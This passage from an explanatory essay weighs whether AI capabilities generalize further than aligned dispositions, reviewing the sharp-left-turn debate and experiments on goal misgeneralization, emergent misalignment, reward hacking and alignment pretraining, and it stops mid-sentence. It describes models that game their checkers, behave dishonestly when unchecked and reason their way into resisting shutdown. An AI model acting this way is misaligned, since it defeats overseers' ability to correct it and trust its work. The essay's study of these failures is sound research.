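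Yue and colleagues found this pattern throughout their tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the pretrained models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test with a 32-billion-parameter model, the pretrained version solved about nine more problems in every hundred when each had 128 attempts. (For programming and visual reasoning, the starting models had already had some fine-tuning.)

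A model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem through faulty reasoning, and this becomes more likely with many attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the pretrained model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses are also very unlikely to pass a full set of tests for a program. The pretrained models could already produce the trained models' solutions with reasonable probability. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, and often narrows the range of problems it can solve. Training on the solutions of a stronger model, by contrast, could widen that range.

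### Whether practice creates new skills

Yue and colleagues' conclusion applies to the methods and models of early 2025, and they expected that longer training, better exploration or interaction over many turns might change it. AlphaZero, which started from random play, shows that reinforcement learning can go beyond its starting point.

Later work on the dispute has focused on combining skills. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones. For instance, a model might be able to reverse a word and to shift each of its letters along the alphabet, but fail to do one after the other. If training on a few combinations taught it to carry out others, it would have gained an ability that neither skill provided alone.

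The alternatives in the title of *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) are hard to separate when a problem has many steps. A model that gets each of 20 steps right half the time solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it succeeds 36% of the time. The model could already do every step before training, but 1,000 attempts at the whole problem would almost certainly all have failed. Greater reliability on individual steps can therefore count as a new skill by any practical test, including the one that Yue and colleagues used. Their results suggest that most of the problems they tested were not of this kind, since the pretrained models solved them within a realistic number of attempts.

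Rewarding only the final answer can also prevent a model from learning to combine steps. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that such training can fail on very simple combinations if the starting model is poor. Suppose the correct first step leads to the right answer only 10% of the time, because the model is bad at the second step, while a shortcut succeeds 20% of the time. Training will then tend to favour the shortcut, even though the correct first step would work better once the model had mastered the second.

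Starting with easier problems could avoid this by making the second step reliable first. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, against Yue and colleagues, that a curriculum can give a model abilities it didn't have before. In *Composition-RL*, gradually combining more problems improved scores, which is consistent with this claim, but better scores alone don't show whether the model can solve problems it couldn't have solved before, even with many attempts.

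Reinforcement learning can probably produce new combinations of skills when the model already has the individual skills and sometimes succeeds at the combined task, or when it trains on easier problems that lead up to that task. The result therefore depends heavily on pretraining. It also means that what a pretrained model can do in one attempt may be a poor guide to what it could do after a little more training.

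### Why frontier models no longer test next-token prediction

Early language models gave fairly good evidence of what predicting text can produce, because many of them had little other training. The leading reasoning models do not, because developers now add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. These problems are usually in mathematics and programming, where a program can check a numerical answer, a formal proof or a piece of code. It is also easy to check whether a model has broken into a computer system. When a frontier model solves a research problem in mathematics or finds a way to exploit a software flaw, the result reflects all of its training and does not show how much pretraining contributed.

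A developer's assurance that it never trained a model specifically to hack would show that the model's hacking ability was unintended, but not that it came from predicting text. Reinforcement learning on ordinary programming rewards a model for reading unfamiliar code, finding faults and trying changes until something works, and an attacker needs the same skills. The ability could therefore be a byproduct of training on programming.

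Testing what next-token prediction alone produces requires the model from before reinforcement learning, which outsiders can test only if the developer releases it. Even then, the test isolates the effect of next-token prediction less well than it used to. As Dalla Riva notes, text written by models enters the training data of later ones, so a newly pretrained model may have learned to predict solutions that an earlier model found through reinforcement learning.

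## The argument that capabilities outrun aligned dispositions

Compression, varied data and competition explain what a model can do. How it tends to use its abilities is a separate question, and some researchers expect its behaviour to get worse as those abilities grow. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares argued that capabilities generalize further than alignment, meaning that a system's abilities carry over to unfamiliar situations more reliably than its good behaviour does. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, made the same claim that year in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. Soares expects a "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities suddenly start to work far outside its training but its alignment does not.

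### The premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many different tasks reward the same general abilities, such as forming accurate beliefs and making good plans.
2. Wherever a system operates, false beliefs lead to failed predictions and bad plans lead to failed projects, so it can find and correct these mistakes.
3. Nothing comparable corrects a system whose aims differ from the ones its developers intended.
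4. Therefore, when a system moves far beyond the situations it was trained in, its abilities tend to carry over, while its aligned aims may not.

Soares supports the first premise by comparing good capabilities to an attractor well, like a hollow that a ball rolls into from many starting points. He argues that very different kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because success at all of them depends on the same logic. That logic doesn't determine what the system is trying to achieve. The theorem by Richens and colleagues is consistent with this view, since its agents receive their goals from outside and can use the same knowledge of the environment to pursue whichever goals they receive.

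*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), an essay from the company Goodfire AI, adds that a model can become more capable even when its training goes wrong. If developers mean to train a model on weather records but load Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, the model will recite the weather badly but may still end up smarter than it was. By contrast, a mistake in training meant to make a model kind would probably give it some other disposition.

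The essay also compares two flaws that training might leave in a model. One is a habit of expecting the answers to logarithm problems to start with a 2. When the model uses such an answer to simulate a suspension bridge in a storm, the simulation fails, and the model can trace the error and stop trusting the habit. The other is a tendency to try to make people dependent on the model, which develops because raters who wanted to reward kindness also rewarded flattery. The model may notice this tendency, but it will judge it by the values it already has, and no failed simulation will show that those values are wrong. A model could want to have the aims its developers intended, but the developers would first have to instil that desire.

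The argument is valid with "may" in its conclusion. Soares makes the stronger claim that alignment will predictably fail, which requires two further premises. The first is that training leaves a system's aims at least somewhat different from the intended ones. The Goodfire essay argues for this premise on the grounds that a truly aligned system would not get the best score. A system with humanlike concern for others might spend part of its time wondering whether it should be doing something better than ten million calculus problems, and would lose out in training to a system with no such doubts. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how large the difference in aims would be.

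The other extra premise is that greater ability makes the difference matter. Soares imagines researchers who train systems in video games to let certain characters remove them from play, and who conclude that the systems will be easy to switch off. A more capable system can work out that it will achieve almost any aim better if it keeps running, so it has a reason to override the trained habit. This reasoning is sound for a system with long-term aims, but a system whose only aim is to finish its current task has much less reason to resist being switched off afterwards. The three premises don't determine which kind of system training produces.

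Soares also says that language models' ability to answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions tells us little about how hard alignment is. He admits that discounting this evidence makes his view awkward to test, since sceptics may remain sceptical until it is too late. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing systems pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn.

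### The human precedent

Soares's central analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an organism's success at passing on its genes, both directly and through relatives. Our ancestors evolved hunger and sexual desire, which served fitness well enough, but no desire for fitness itself. Apes could not have reasoned about fitness anyway. Humans can, but they did not adopt it as their aim. They invented condoms and still enjoy good food for its own sake.

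Human abilities reached far beyond anything selection had favoured directly. People landed on the Moon, though their ancestors were never selected for rocket engineering. Wallace's puzzle concerned such surplus abilities, but he did not consider that people also acquired motives that no longer served the process that produced them. Yudkowsky stresses that this break between motives and selection came late, in a short burst of new technology that included contraception, rather than directly after farming began, some 40,000 years into a roughly 50,000-year rise. On this reading, a long record of good behaviour is weak evidence of how a system will behave after its next large gain in ability.

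The Goodfire essay uses the same history to illustrate how people correct some evolved responses but not others. Adrenaline helps a person facing a tiger but hurts one taking a mathematics test, so people learn to calm themselves before tests. They make no similar effort to redirect their sexual desires toward reproduction.

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell replies that human intelligence was an enormous success by evolution's measure. He argues that if intelligent species commonly lost interest in reproducing, the historical record should contain the ruins of civilizations built by dinosaurs or elephants that stopped having offspring. The missing ruins are weak evidence, because only one species is known to have reached this level of intelligence. The large human population also doesn't show that people want above all to pass on their genes. If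 they did, they would pay large sums for the chance to be sperm donors. Cannell's reply shows that a process can get a good result for a long time from agents that do not share its objective. This is somewhat reassuring, but Soares's argument concerns what happens when such agents can remake their surroundings.

### Differences between evolution and training

How much the human case can predict depends on how far natural selection resembles gradient descent. They differ in at least four relevant ways:

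| | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | A genome of about 750 megabytes, which guides the growth of a brain | Every parameter in the network, of which there may be hundreds of billions |
| What it can favour | Whatever helps an organism pass on its genes | Any behaviour that developers can score |
| Learning outside its control | A lifetime of learning in every brain | Mostly what a model picks up from its prompt |
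| Opportunities for correction | Once a generation, through births and deaths | Every training step, and whenever developers retrain the model |

The strongest attack on the precedent is Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), which first compares the speed of learning with the speed of evolution. If a brain makes two small adjustments per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection adjusts the genome once. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, but human culture passes some of it on. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches the next generation, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as the genome does.

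Pope argues that this explains the sudden rise of human abilities. Brains had been improving gradually, and culture then removed a bottleneck that had wasted almost all of their learning. AI development has no comparable waste to eliminate. Developers put most of their computation into one large training run, where the model learns from the accumulated written record from the start, instead of training billions of separate models and deleting them after each small change to the design.

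Pope explains the gap between human motives and fitness in a similar way. The genome builds a reward system that responds to things like sugar and pain, not to fitness, and the brain learns from those rewards. A person who grows up today is therefore a new learner, trained by the old reward system on new experiences, rather than an ancient human moved to a new environment. To repeat evolution's failure, developers would have to create a learner whose rewards left out human values, let it do billions of times as much learning as the process that created it, and never intervene. He thinks nobody would do this, even if they cared only about capabilities.

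*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* observes that Pope takes evolutionary history to support neither optimism nor pessimism. He accepts that capabilities could still rise quickly if AI systems do AI research or improve their own training data, and he considers the second route riskier because data shape a model's values more than its design does. But he expects existing alignment methods to keep working through such advances, as they have through earlier changes in how developers build and train models. His evidence comes mostly from modest changes, so it is weaker for a large one. Defenders of the argument can also point out that none of its three premises is about genomes, so if Pope is right, the premises are not refuted, though they lose their only full-scale example.

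In the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, the optimist, Simplicia, raises a related objection, that developers constantly train networks to do specific things and get what they trained for. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks training can't shape behaviour at all. Soares's claim is narrower, since his imaginary laboratory also gets the behaviour it wants during training.

Yudkowsky and Soares have since used the differences between the two processes to support their own position. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, first points out that AIs learn from human text and artificial tasks instead of from life among hunter-gatherers. Its main argument concerns the size of the human genome, which has about 3 billion positions, each holding one of four letters. At 2 bits per position, that is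 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, about a thousand times as much as the genome.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this narrow bottleneck helped make people honest. Our ancestors benefited from seeming trustworthy long before they were clever enough to judge when a lie was safe. A genome is too small to hold a complete guide to lying, so the simplest way to build a creature that seemed like a good friend was to build one that really cared about its friends. Gradient descent can instill an immense number of conversational habits, so it could produce the appearance of friendship without the motive. They add that even most evolved animals did not turn out like us; lions, for example, often kill other lions' cubs.

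This weakens the inference that training is safer than evolution because it is better controlled. It is still a conjecture, because biologists have no settled account of how human honesty evolved, and people learn to lie when it benefits them. The bottleneck argument also leaves out that developers can reward honesty itself wherever they can recognize it, so the disagreement is about how often they can recognize it.

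### Whether values are easier to learn than abilities

Beren Millidge accepts that one of the two generalizes further, but thinks it is alignment. *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) takes its cue from a remark in a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The paper conjectured that the reward model usually generalizes better than the model it trains. Millidge gives five reasons to expect this:

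- Reward models often need only a small addition to a language model, sometimes a single layer, which suggests that judging is easy once a model understands the world.
- A system that is unsure about an outcome can assume that it is bad and will usually do fine, whereas uncertainty about how to achieve something is much harder to handle.
- Checking is generally easier than producing. It takes far less work to verify a proof than to find one.
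- People's problems come mostly from not knowing what they want or being unable to get it, and rarely from mistaking a bad situation for a good one.
- Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are any good at getting it.

He adds that people discuss their values constantly, so a model learns about them from ordinary text with almost no extra training. The argument has force because preferences can extend to things that nobody knows how to do. Someone with no idea how to make a super-plague can still firmly oppose making one. If developers can give a system that preference, the preference need not become less reliable as the system gets better at biology.

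The best answer distinguishes capabilities from dispositions. Judging whether people would approve of an action is a capability, and Millidge's evidence shows that it is fairly easy to acquire. A model may have this capability without acting on it. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that a model can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk, and can likewise predict friendly behaviour without being friendly. The example of children also gives less support than it seems to, because it shows that children know their own desires early, not that they reliably acquire the desires their parents hope for.

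Millidge would presumably reply that developers can connect the judgement to the behaviour by training the model against its own understanding of human values. He acknowledges that a model trained hard enough against a reward model can find the reward model's mistakes. Suppose the reward model badly overrates one action in a thousand, and the model being trained picks the highest-scoring action. If it considers 10 actions, the chance that at least one of them is overrated is about 1%. If it considers 10,000, the chance is above 99.99%. A judge good enough for a weak model may therefore fail for a strong one, even though judging remains easier than acting. Limiting how far training can move the model reduces the problem, as does improving the judge. Millidge also says that he does not fully understand how to instil values in the parts of a system that act from habit instead of planning, which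 is close to what the pessimists say is missing.

### A version without evolution

In 2025 the researcher Steven Byrnes tried to work out how much of the pessimists' argument holds without the comparison between evolution and training. He agrees with Pope that the two processes are too different for one to offer detailed lessons about the other. He prefers an analogy in which the genome corresponds to the code developers write, including the reward function, and training corresponds to a brain's learning within a lifetime.

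Byrnes illustrates the analogy by replacing evolution with a fictional designer called Ev. About 100,000 years ago, Ev wants to build humans who pass on their genes. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and sensible inborn drives, such as an aversion to injury and a liking for sweet food, and tests them in Africa, where they do well. She then leaves and returns in the present day to find ice cream, video games, hormonal contraception, and people who take drugs to suppress the hunger she designed. Her design has not changed, but people have used their abilities to create situations she never tested.

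Byrnes calls the important ability autonomous learning. A group of mathematicians who spend a month locked in a building with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. This takes three things:

- generating new ideas
- selecting the good ones
- building further ideas on those

AlphaZero did all of this for chess, where the rules determine who has won. A proof-checking program can select ideas in formal mathematics. Humans can also select ideas where no such check exists, because they can often tell whether an idea makes sense. Byrnes argued that the language models then available could not keep building on their own discoveries to any significant degree. For example, they could not permanently discard a belief after finding it was wrong.

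A system that could do all this in any field would keep creating new concepts and options for itself. Byrnes therefore thinks that the good conduct of current models does not settle the main question. Millidge's argument shows that a robust desire to be helpful could guide a system through many new situations, but not that the desire will survive when the system's whole way of understanding the world changes. Byrnes argues that testing before release cannot settle this either, for the same reason that nobody can predict a person's values decades ahead by watching how they answer one question.

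The best reply is that developers, unlike Ev, who was absent for 100,000 years, can watch a system as it learns, inspect its internal representations and correct it. If each new system is only slightly more capable than the last, they can also discover that a method is failing before the failure becomes dangerous. Byrnes takes this reply seriously, but he mainly doubts that people could keep up with a system that does most of the discovering. He considers it unclear whether a system that applies its full learning ability to technical problems would also rethink its motives, and he regards the situation as neither safe by default nor hopeless. The original argument thus remains as a warning only about systems that learn without limit and without close supervision.

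### If abilities are byproducts of compression

Each explanation of surplus ability has consequences for dispositions, but the inferences vary in strength. Some are valid because the conclusion follows from the explanation alone. Others are plausible because they need an extra assumption that has some evidence behind it, and the rest are unsupported.

A model that predicts its training text as well as possible must represent the writers' dispositions wherever these affect the wording. This follows from Dalla Riva's theorem about the lamp if we replace the lamp, which is on or off, with a writer who is honest or lying. It is plausible that real models also represent these dispositions, and there is direct evidence for some traits. In a summary of an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, Zershaaneh Qureshi explains that researchers can compare examples with and without a trait such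 as sycophancy to find something like an internal dial, which they can turn up or down.

It is also plausible that a pretrained model's own dispositions are byproducts of representing other people's. Such a model continues a quarrel rudely and a nurse's advice kindly because those continuations are likely given the text. Later training would then make some of these characters more prominent. If one broad trait takes fewer bits to encode than hundreds of separate rules of conduct, the model should tend to learn the trait, and its behavior should generalize widely. But language models do arithmetic with many overlapping partial rules, which is a reason not to count on this.

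The compression explanation does not show that the trait will be the one the developers wanted. Suppose that raters make 10,000 judgements, and that in 100 of them, all about users' own poems, they prefer flattery to honesty. A model that is always honest mispredicts those 100, and each misprediction adds, say, 1 bit to the total description. If the exception "flatter people about their poems" takes 50 bits to encode, including it shortens the total by 50 bits. With only 20 such judgements, including it would lengthen the total by 30 bits, so the always-honest model would give the shorter description. A preference for short descriptions can therefore protect a disposition from occasional errors in the training signal, but it preserves errors that are common and regular. Millidge may be right that human values are fairly simple, but a learner that compresses its training signal learns what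 the raters rewarded.

### If abilities come from varied data

Training a model on more tasks scored only by their results doesn't directly reward aligned conduct, because a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem doesn't check whether the model was honest in reaching it. If developers add a million such problems and no further training in conduct, they increase the variety of training that builds general ability but not the variety that could build general good conduct. This is the clearest case in which one of the three explanations supports Soares and Yudkowsky's argument.

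Developers can also vary training on conduct, and dispositions then plausibly generalize much as abilities do. Regression models trained on a narrow range of tasks failed outside that range. Similarly, a model that has learned good conduct in thousands of short conversations may behave well in most new conversations but less reliably over a week of unsupervised work. Developers can add long tasks to the training, but they cannot easily add a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe, and a capable model may recognize a simulated one.

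A model that can tell such situations apart may also learn to behave differently in them. Suppose a dishonest shortcut has a value of −1 when someone checks the work and +1 when nobody does, and that 90% of the work is checked. A model that can't tell the two cases apart will estimate the shortcut's value at −0.8 and avoid it everywhere. By Dalla Riva's formula, treating the cases alike adds an average squared error of 0.9 × 0.1 × 2² = 0.36, so an optimal learner keeps them separate if it can, and takes the shortcut when nobody is checking. This inference is valid for an optimal learner and plausible for real models. It implies that improving a model's ability to tell situations apart could change its behavior even if what training rewarded stayed the same.

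### If abilities come from competition

Competition rewards deception in any game where deception helps to win. This applies even to Kuhn poker, one of the games that Liu and colleagues used for self-play. If a player bets only with the best card, opponents soon learn to fold whenever he bets, so good play includes some bluffing with the worst card. Negotiation with hidden preferences similarly rewards working out what the other side wants while concealing one's own position.

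These skills would plausibly also be useful outside the game, since modelling an opponent has much in common with modelling a colleague or a supervisor. But there is no evidence so far that a model trained on such games will tend to deceive the people it works for. Liu and colleagues tested whether self-play improved reasoning, not whether it made models less honest, and a model that can bluff at cards may still be honest everywhere else.

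Support is also lacking for the more hopeful inference that competition and cooperation among AI systems would produce friendship and fairness, as they did among humans. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even evolution would produce the same values if it started again from jellyfish, and they think gradient descent in a simulated tribe is even less likely to do so. Games that reward cooperation might teach a model to cooperate when it benefits, but it could learn this without caring about its partners.

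Even without a rival player, a model can be rewarded for outwitting the program that checks its answers. If the program accepts code that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected results, training reinforces that trick along with honest solutions. The Goodfire essay points out that defeating a good checker takes intelligence and persistence, so even this kind of failure builds ability. It plausibly also strengthens a tendency to look for loopholes, especially if the model succeeds in many different environments and nobody corrects it.

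## How trained dispositions generalize in experiments

Soares and Yudkowsky claim that abilities carry over to new situations more reliably than aligned dispositions do. A fair test would measure an ability and a disposition before and after the same change of situation. Suppose a model's exam score drops from 80% to 75% when the questions are in Swahili instead of English. This result supports the claim only if the model also helps with harmful requests much more often in Swahili. The model must also have learned to refuse such requests in English, because a disposition that training never produced cannot fail to carry over.

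Few studies meet these conditions. Researchers who study abilities rarely also test conduct, and those who study conduct often check abilities only to make sure the model still works. Measuring only one is not enough, because equally able models can behave quite differently. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026), 14 models did almost equally well at a shopping task, but their scores for identifying the task the user had in mind varied almost threefold.

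### One change applied to both

Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) came closest to a fair test in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*. They rewrote ordinary test questions and harmful requests using the same simple rule, which changed how the text looked but not what it meant. Examples in the prompt showed the models how to read the rewritten text. Gemini 3 Flash lost 7.3 percentage points on a test of general knowledge, nothing on science questions and 2.0 points on school mathematics, while its rate of harmful answers rose from 2.3% to 43.0%. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate rose from 0% to 12.0%. Its science and mathematics scores stayed high, but its general knowledge score fell more than Gemini's.

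Results for another model, GPT-4.1 mini, show why both measurements are necessary. Before any training on the rewritten text, it got every ability question wrong and gave no harmful answers, so it looked safe only because it lacked the ability to answer. After fine-tuning, it regained most of its ability, and 74.3% of its answers to rewritten harmful requests were harmful. That figure is weaker evidence than the results for Gemini and Claude because a tenth of the fine-tuning data consisted of harmful examples, which partly taught the behaviour. The researchers report that the gap can also appear after fine-tuning on harmless text alone.

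These results support the pessimists for this kind of change. But safety training may have covered fewer kinds of text than pretraining did, so the results do not show that dispositions are inherently fragile. The two measurements also have no common scale, so a 7-point loss in knowledge cannot be compared directly with a 41-point rise in harmful answers. Each test had only 100 examples, and both models now have more capable successors.

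### Skill in pursuit of the wrong goal

The best-known experiments on this question are older and use video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. Software generated the levels, so the agent could not memorize a route, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end. The reward was correct throughout, since the agent received 10 points for collecting the coin and nothing for anything else.

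Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization: in a new situation the agent earns little reward because it competently pursues a different goal. To separate this from a plain loss of skill, they compare two probabilities for the path τ that the agent takes. Misgeneralization requires a low reward and

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ),

where p_agt(τ) is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some goal, and p_dev(τ) is its probability if the agent follows a pattern with no goal. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent walking to the goal's old location was pursuing a goal. For an agent that got stuck when its starting point changed, the probability was 0.07.

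An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its success rate should be compared with a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), which used its own scoring method, a baseline agent got the coin 55.50% of the time, and the normally trained agent got it only 3.63 percentage points more often. Langosco and colleagues let their agent pass through the wall at the end of the level to find out what it was pursuing. It kept moving right all 114 times it got there.

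Variety in training prevented the error only when it included the coin's position. Endless new levels had not helped, because the coin was at the end of every one. Randomizing the coin's position in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected them wherever they were.

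The researchers behind CoinRun chose a change that affects the goal and leaves the skill alone, so it is not quite a fair test of which fails more easily. Running past obstacles to the end works equally well wherever the coin is. New kinds of obstacle might have made the agent's skill fail while leaving its goal intact. Langosco and colleagues also did not measure how often the agent died or got stuck on the altered levels, only on the training levels. A later study, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), did check skill on altered levels in similar games, and found that pursuit of the wrong goal explained most of the lost reward. The experiments show that a goal can fail while a skill survives, but not that this is what usually happens.

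Training sometimes leaves the right goal ambiguous. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the designers wanted the agent to seek yellow objects or lines, and its training was consistent with both.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one object and then another, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. They gave every object a score s for each agent and predicted the agent's choices with

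P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

An object that scores 1 point higher than another should be chosen over it 73% of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the others, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences even among objects they had not seen in training. In these mazes, unlike Langosco's, shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second. When both goals shared a feature, such as being a cross, the agent also learned less about what was new in the second goal. If language models are similar, early training could limit what they learn from later safety training, though small networks trained in mazes differ greatly from language models.

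The same ambiguity arises in language models. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, fine-tuned two models on identical conversations that expressed preferences among cheeses. One had previously been trained on documents that explained these preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a fondness for American products. Each model then applied its explanation to other choices. The researchers also used documents about a model's intended values to substantially reduce misconduct in tests of autonomous agents. An explanation a model has already learned can therefore determine which of several possible lessons it takes from its training, as the randomly placed coins did.

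### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer programming requests with insecure code that users had not asked for, without warning them. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

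Two controls helped to identify the cause. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and apparently neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change. Betley and colleagues suggested that it is hard to explain why an assistant would secretly add security holes to a stranger's program unless it has bad intentions, while supplying insecure examples for a lesson has an obvious innocent explanation.

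Later experiments gave more complicated results. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked them eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. They asked the questions both plainly and with an instruction to format the answer like code. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

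| Training | Model | Plain questions | With a cue from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

The last row corrects one of the original controls, because those models were misaligned when the question mentioned a class. With the same cue, models trained on secure code stayed near zero, and GPT-4o trained on the teaching examples hardly reacted (0.3%).

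In another experiment, a fifth of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The bad disposition had spread well beyond recipes, but only to sea-related contexts like those of the bad examples, much as an optimal learner takes a dishonest shortcut only when nobody is checking. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports a compatible result from the models' activations. In all twelve of its settings, the trained model was less likely to give misaligned answers to prompts that the original model had represented as less similar to the harmful training data.

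Training that seems harmless can also have side effects. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) strengthened 24 traits one at a time in three models, by prompting or further training, and measured how the other traits changed. Untargeted traits typically shifted about a quarter as much as the targeted one. Training for cooperation made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and training for duty-based ethics strengthened self-preservation. The researchers ran each combination only once and relied on a language model to score the answers.

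Results from other models were the best predictor of these side effects of fine-tuning, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 reached about 0.35, and predictions based on correlations between similar traits in people reached 0.32. Developers therefore cannot rely on intuition about which dispositions go together.

### Reward hacking and its side effects

Insecure code is an artificial case, because a developer would not normally train a model on it. Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the checker, can arise in ordinary reinforcement learning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic led by Monte MacDiarmid studied it in the kind of training the company uses for its products. As Dubiński and colleagues describe the results, misalignment spread beyond the hacking. After further training on human feedback, the model was still misaligned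 in some contexts.

Inoculation prompting substantially reduced the spread from reward hacking to other misconduct. During training, the prompt tells the model that reward hacking is allowed. The model may still learn to hack, but hacking with permission is not a sign of dishonesty, so learning it is less likely to change how the model behaves elsewhere. The same distinction applies to insecure code written for a class and insecure code given to an unsuspecting user, since only the second is deceptive.

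Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation can leave misalignment that certain prompts bring out. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for false answers. When later tests repeated that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if it had been trained on another model's answers, and 11.6% if it had been trained on its own. Training on its own answers is closer to reinforcement learning, so inoculation may work better in practice than in most of their experiments. In other tests, even a prompt asking for truthfulness triggered misalignment in an inoculated model. Training on ordinary good examples also reduced misalignment but didn't eliminate it. After 10,000 such examples, a GPT-4o model previously trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with a coding cue, about ten times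 its rate without one.

In these experiments, a few thousand examples of one kind of bad conduct changed how models behaved on very different subjects. This counts against the idea that abilities generalize broadly while dispositions stay tied to the training examples. If a model can infer a general character from bad examples, it can presumably infer one from good examples too. But broad generalization also makes mistakes in training more serious, because a flaw in one checker can affect conduct that the checker never scored.

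### Good conduct from pretraining text

The most direct evidence that good dispositions can spread comes from Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens and varied only what the text said about AI. For some models, about 1% of the training text was invented articles, stories and lectures in which AI systems behaved well or badly in high-stakes situations. The models then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios. The table shows how often they chose the misaligned one.

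| Pretraining text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The right-hand column matters more, because the good documents worked just as well on scenarios they did not describe. The bad documents had a weak effect that did not extend to new scenarios. All the models then went through identical further training for helpfulness and safety. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the good documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on the bad documents also ended up better aligned than the one trained on ordinary text, possibly because later training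 can more easily correct bad conduct that a model has learned clearly. The interventions lowered average performance on seven ability tests by at most 4 percentage points.

However, choosing between two written options is an easy test of character. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from adding the same documents late in pretraining. Documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in situations close to those described, but the effect tended to disappear after training for reasoning. In more realistic tests with conversations and autonomous tasks, models trained on good documents scored about the same as models trained on bad ones. The effect on multiple-choice scenarios is therefore real but may be a poor guide to how a model behaves when it works on its own for hours.

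### Automated repair of known failures

Developers can also target bad dispositions one at a time. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave this job to AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents invented training methods for ten failures, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and reward hacking, and tried them on small models. On each test the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

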